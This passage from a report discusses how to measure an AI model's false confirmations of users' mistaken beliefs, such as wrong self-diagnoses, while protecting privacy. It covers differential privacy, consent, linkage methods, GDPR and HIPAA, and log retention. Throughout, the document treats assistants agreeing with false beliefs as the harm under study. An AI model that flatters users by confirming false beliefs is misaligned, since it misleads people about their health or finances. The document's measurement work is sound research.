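Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the three studies' results and failed. However, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that layered protections of this kind can still leak medical details. They tested a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical chats. Clio's safeguards depend partly on models following instructions, so no one can prove how much they protect users.

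### Guarantees from added noise

Differential privacy provides a guarantee of that kind. It limits how much one person's record can change what gets published. For any possible result,

chance of the result with the record ≤ e^ε × chance of the result without it

where ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a neighbour is among a clinic's false confirmations. Seeing the published figure can raise that to at most 23% if ε is 1, and 11% if ε is 0.1.

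The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on both sides. If each person can change the count by at most one, the noise has a scale of 1/ε, and 95% of the time it is smaller than

ln(20) / ε ≈ 3 / ε

Suppose that one clinic accounts for 12 of the 1,200 false confirmations in the invented example.

| ε | Noise, 95% of the time | Clinic's published count (really 12) | Overall published count (really 1,200) |
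|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | within 3 | 9 to 15 | 1,197 to 1,203 |
| 0.1 | within 30 | −18 to 42 | 1,170 to 1,230 |

With ε at 0.1, the overall count is still accurate to 2.5%, but the clinic's count is useless. The noise is the same size whatever the true count, so the counts for small groups become unusable first.

A minimum group size can hide harm that is concentrated in small groups. Suppose 40 of the 3,000 false beliefs concern the same drug, and the assistant confirmed 36 of them. A minimum of 50 would hide this group. Leaving the group out changes the false-confirmation rate only from 40% to 39%, so readers couldn't tell from the total that anything was missing. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after the Imperial College audit. However, noise and minimums need only apply to what leaves the company, so a small internal team with permission to examine such groups could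 still find the problem.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private alternative to Clio. The system adds noise when it groups conversations and counts each group's members, and it skips any group whose noisy count is too low. A model then picks keywords from a fixed list for a sample of conversations in each remaining group. The system adds noise again and passes the most common keywords to another model, which writes the summary without seeing any conversation. The privacy guarantee holds even if the models don't follow their instructions.

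The privacy guarantee, though, applies to each conversation rather than each user. If someone has ten conversations about the same illness, each protected at ε = 1, the guarantee for that person weakens to ε = 10, which raises the e^ε bound from about 2.7 to about 22,000. A study of false confirmations should therefore set ε per user.

Repeated publication weakens the guarantee in the same way. If a developer revises a month's count six times as late verdicts arrive, and adds fresh noise at ε = 1 each time, the total is ε = 6. To keep the total at 1, the developer must use about 0.17 for each version, which makes each count accurate only to within about 18. Fewer revisions would make each count more accurate.

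### Four ways to join a conversation to its outcome

Each way of linking shows different people different things, and each loses different users.

| Method | Who sees what | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and a follow-up interview | Researchers see the chat and hear what happened next | People who refuse, can't be reached or never learned the outcome |
| Grading inside the hospital or firm | Its staff see both the chat and the outcome; the provider sees only totals | People who used a personal chatbot or were treated elsewhere |
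| Encrypted matching | The provider sees chats, the hospital sees records, and both see the combined totals | People whose details don't match |
| Secure research environment | Approved researchers see linked records without names; only checked totals leave | People who object, and groups too small to publish |

Asking users for consent is the simplest method. Anthropic proposed follow-up interviews in its guidance study, and it already has a tool for conducting them. It tells participants that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude and compare their answers across interviews. A summary might not show whether Claude had agreed with a particular belief, so a study of false confirmations would need permission to use the conversation itself.

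Medical records could provide better evidence than a patient's memory. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* explains that users can connect their medical records to their accounts. With a user's permission, a researcher could compare what the user said about the sore calf with the records of the scan that followed, without asking the hospital for them. People who connect their records may be more careful about their health than other users, and only some providers support the connection.

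People who consent may differ from those who refuse in ways that change the result. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 false beliefs in the invented example concern health, and the assistant confirmed 600 of those and 600 of the other 2,000. If 10% of the health group and 40% of the others agree to take part, the study will include 900 people, and the assistant will have confirmed the false beliefs of 300 of them. The measured false-confirmation rate would be 33% instead of 40%. Weighting by topic, as with missing verdicts, restores the 40% if, within each topic, the people who took part resemble those who refused.

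It helps to ask for consent at the time of the conversation, because the outcome may affect who agrees later. Someone who lost money after the assistant agreed with them may be unusually eager to take part, or too embarrassed to do so. But people who know during the conversation that researchers will check their beliefs may state them more cautiously. Asking separately for the chat and then the medical record gives users more control but reduces the number who take part. If 60% agree each time, 36% remain.

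A company can partly check for this bias without outcome data by comparing how often the assistant confirmed beliefs across the whole log with how often it did so for users who consented. If the rate is 75% for all users but 60% for those who consented, the two groups differ. Matching rates would be reassuring but wouldn't prove that false beliefs were equally common in both groups.

Grading inside the organisation that holds the outcomes avoids moving sensitive files. Penda's clinics already store the AI tool's colours beside the patients' notes. OpenAI is testing a related way to detect misuse. Automated checks run on content that the customer stores or encrypts, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any alert. A grader could similarly send the provider only four totals: true beliefs confirmed, true beliefs not confirmed, false beliefs confirmed and false beliefs not confirmed.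 But a hospital may be reluctant to publish its staff's mistakes, and employees may not feel free to refuse if their employer asks to check their chats.

In encrypted matching, the provider and the hospital each convert details such as email addresses and birth dates into codes. A protocol called private set intersection then finds the codes that both sides hold, without revealing the others. Extended versions can count how many matched patients had a clot after the assistant agreed with them. Ordinary scrambling wouldn't protect these details, because someone could scramble every possible phone number and look for matches. A user who gave the chatbot a different email address from the one the hospital has will look like someone who never had a clot, unless the researcher leaves unmatched people out.

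A secure research environment is a computer system, often run by a public body, where approved researchers can analyse sensitive data but can't download it. It is the best of the four for checking labels and running replays across many users, because researchers can read the conversations. But removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous, because someone who describes their symptoms may also mention their employer, street and daughter's school.

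### What the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the use of personal data to purposes compatible with the one it was collected for. Scientific research counts as compatible, according to *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Commercial research can qualify if it is genuinely scientific, but a routine quality check might not. The company also needs a legal basis for the research. If it relied on users' consent to something else when it collected the data, it may have to ask them again.

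The same draft lets researchers store data for longer than the original purpose required if they name at least an area of research and show that the future work is reasonably foreseeable. Measuring how often the assistant confirmed wrong self-diagnoses would probably be a specific enough purpose, but researchers could not keep every chat just in case it proves useful.

Data on health, religion, politics and sexuality have stronger protection. To use them, a researcher needs either the person's explicit consent or a European or national law that permits the work. The researcher can ask for consent once for a whole area of research, or again for each project. National rules may add conditions, so a study that is lawful in one EU country may not be in another.

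Linking also creates new information. The provider knows that someone blamed a muscle for their symptoms, and the hospital knows that someone had a clot, but only the linked record shows that a particular person was wrong about their own illness. A linked record could also show that an engineer misjudged an outage, which an employer could use in a performance review. The belief may also concern someone else, such as a colleague whom the user accused, who has had no chance to consent.

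The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) offer a way to tell such facts from general findings, which is to remove one person's records and check whether the conclusion about that person still follows. "The assistant confirmed 40% of false beliefs" would barely change without the engineer's records, but "this engineer blamed the wrong cause" depends on them. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison.

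Whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent institute, and the question is whether the institute could identify anyone. If the institute also held chat logs with dates and symptoms, it might be able to match them to the excerpts, which could then become personal data in its hands. A linkage study needs such matches, but a successful match is also evidence that the data weren't anonymous.

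Both sets of guidelines are consultation drafts, and the EU is also discussing changes to the GDPR itself, as the law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) notes.

Whether HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies depends on who holds the data. It covers healthcare providers and insurers but generally not consumer chatbots, as Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology explains in Cloudwards' *ChatGPT Health’s Launches Amid Privacy, Security and Accuracy Concerns*. HIPAA can therefore protect a message about a sore calf in a hospital's system, while the same message in a personal chatbot account can have little protection beyond the company's own policy.

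The hospital's records are harder to obtain than the conversation logs. HIPAA generally lets a hospital share identifiable records for research if the patient authorises it in writing or a review board waives that requirement. A hospital can also sign an agreement to share a "limited data set", which leaves out names and contact details but can include exact dates. HIPAA's simplest method of full de-identification keeps only the year of each date, so a researcher couldn't tell whether the scan came eight days after the conversation or eight months before it.

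### Keeping logs for longer

The case for keeping logs longer is that some harm becomes visible only with time. Anthropic made a similar argument about misuse in June 2026, when it began requiring business customers of its most capable models to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days. It said that some attacks show up only across many sessions. It often takes more than 30 days to discover a false confirmation, and a company that has deleted its logs by then can't learn from its assistant's mistake.

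Customers objected to the 30-day retention rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models, and that companies including Microsoft restricted internal use of them. Within three months, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule remains the default, but eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention until that system is available to them. Longer retention can also bias a study, because the organisations with the most sensitive conversations are the most likely to leave.

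Stored conversations can also be used for purposes nobody planned. During the *New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, normally within 30 days of a user's request. Thieves can also steal a log, and if it had verdicts attached, they would learn which users had been wrong about an illness or an investment.

A developer can keep a sample of transcripts and delete the rest on the normal schedule. In the invented example, estimating the false-confirmation rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 false beliefs, or roughly 1,230 randomly chosen conversations if all of them receive verdicts. Separate estimates for ten topics would take about ten times as many. These samples are small enough for the developer to ask each user for permission and keep the transcripts for a year or more.
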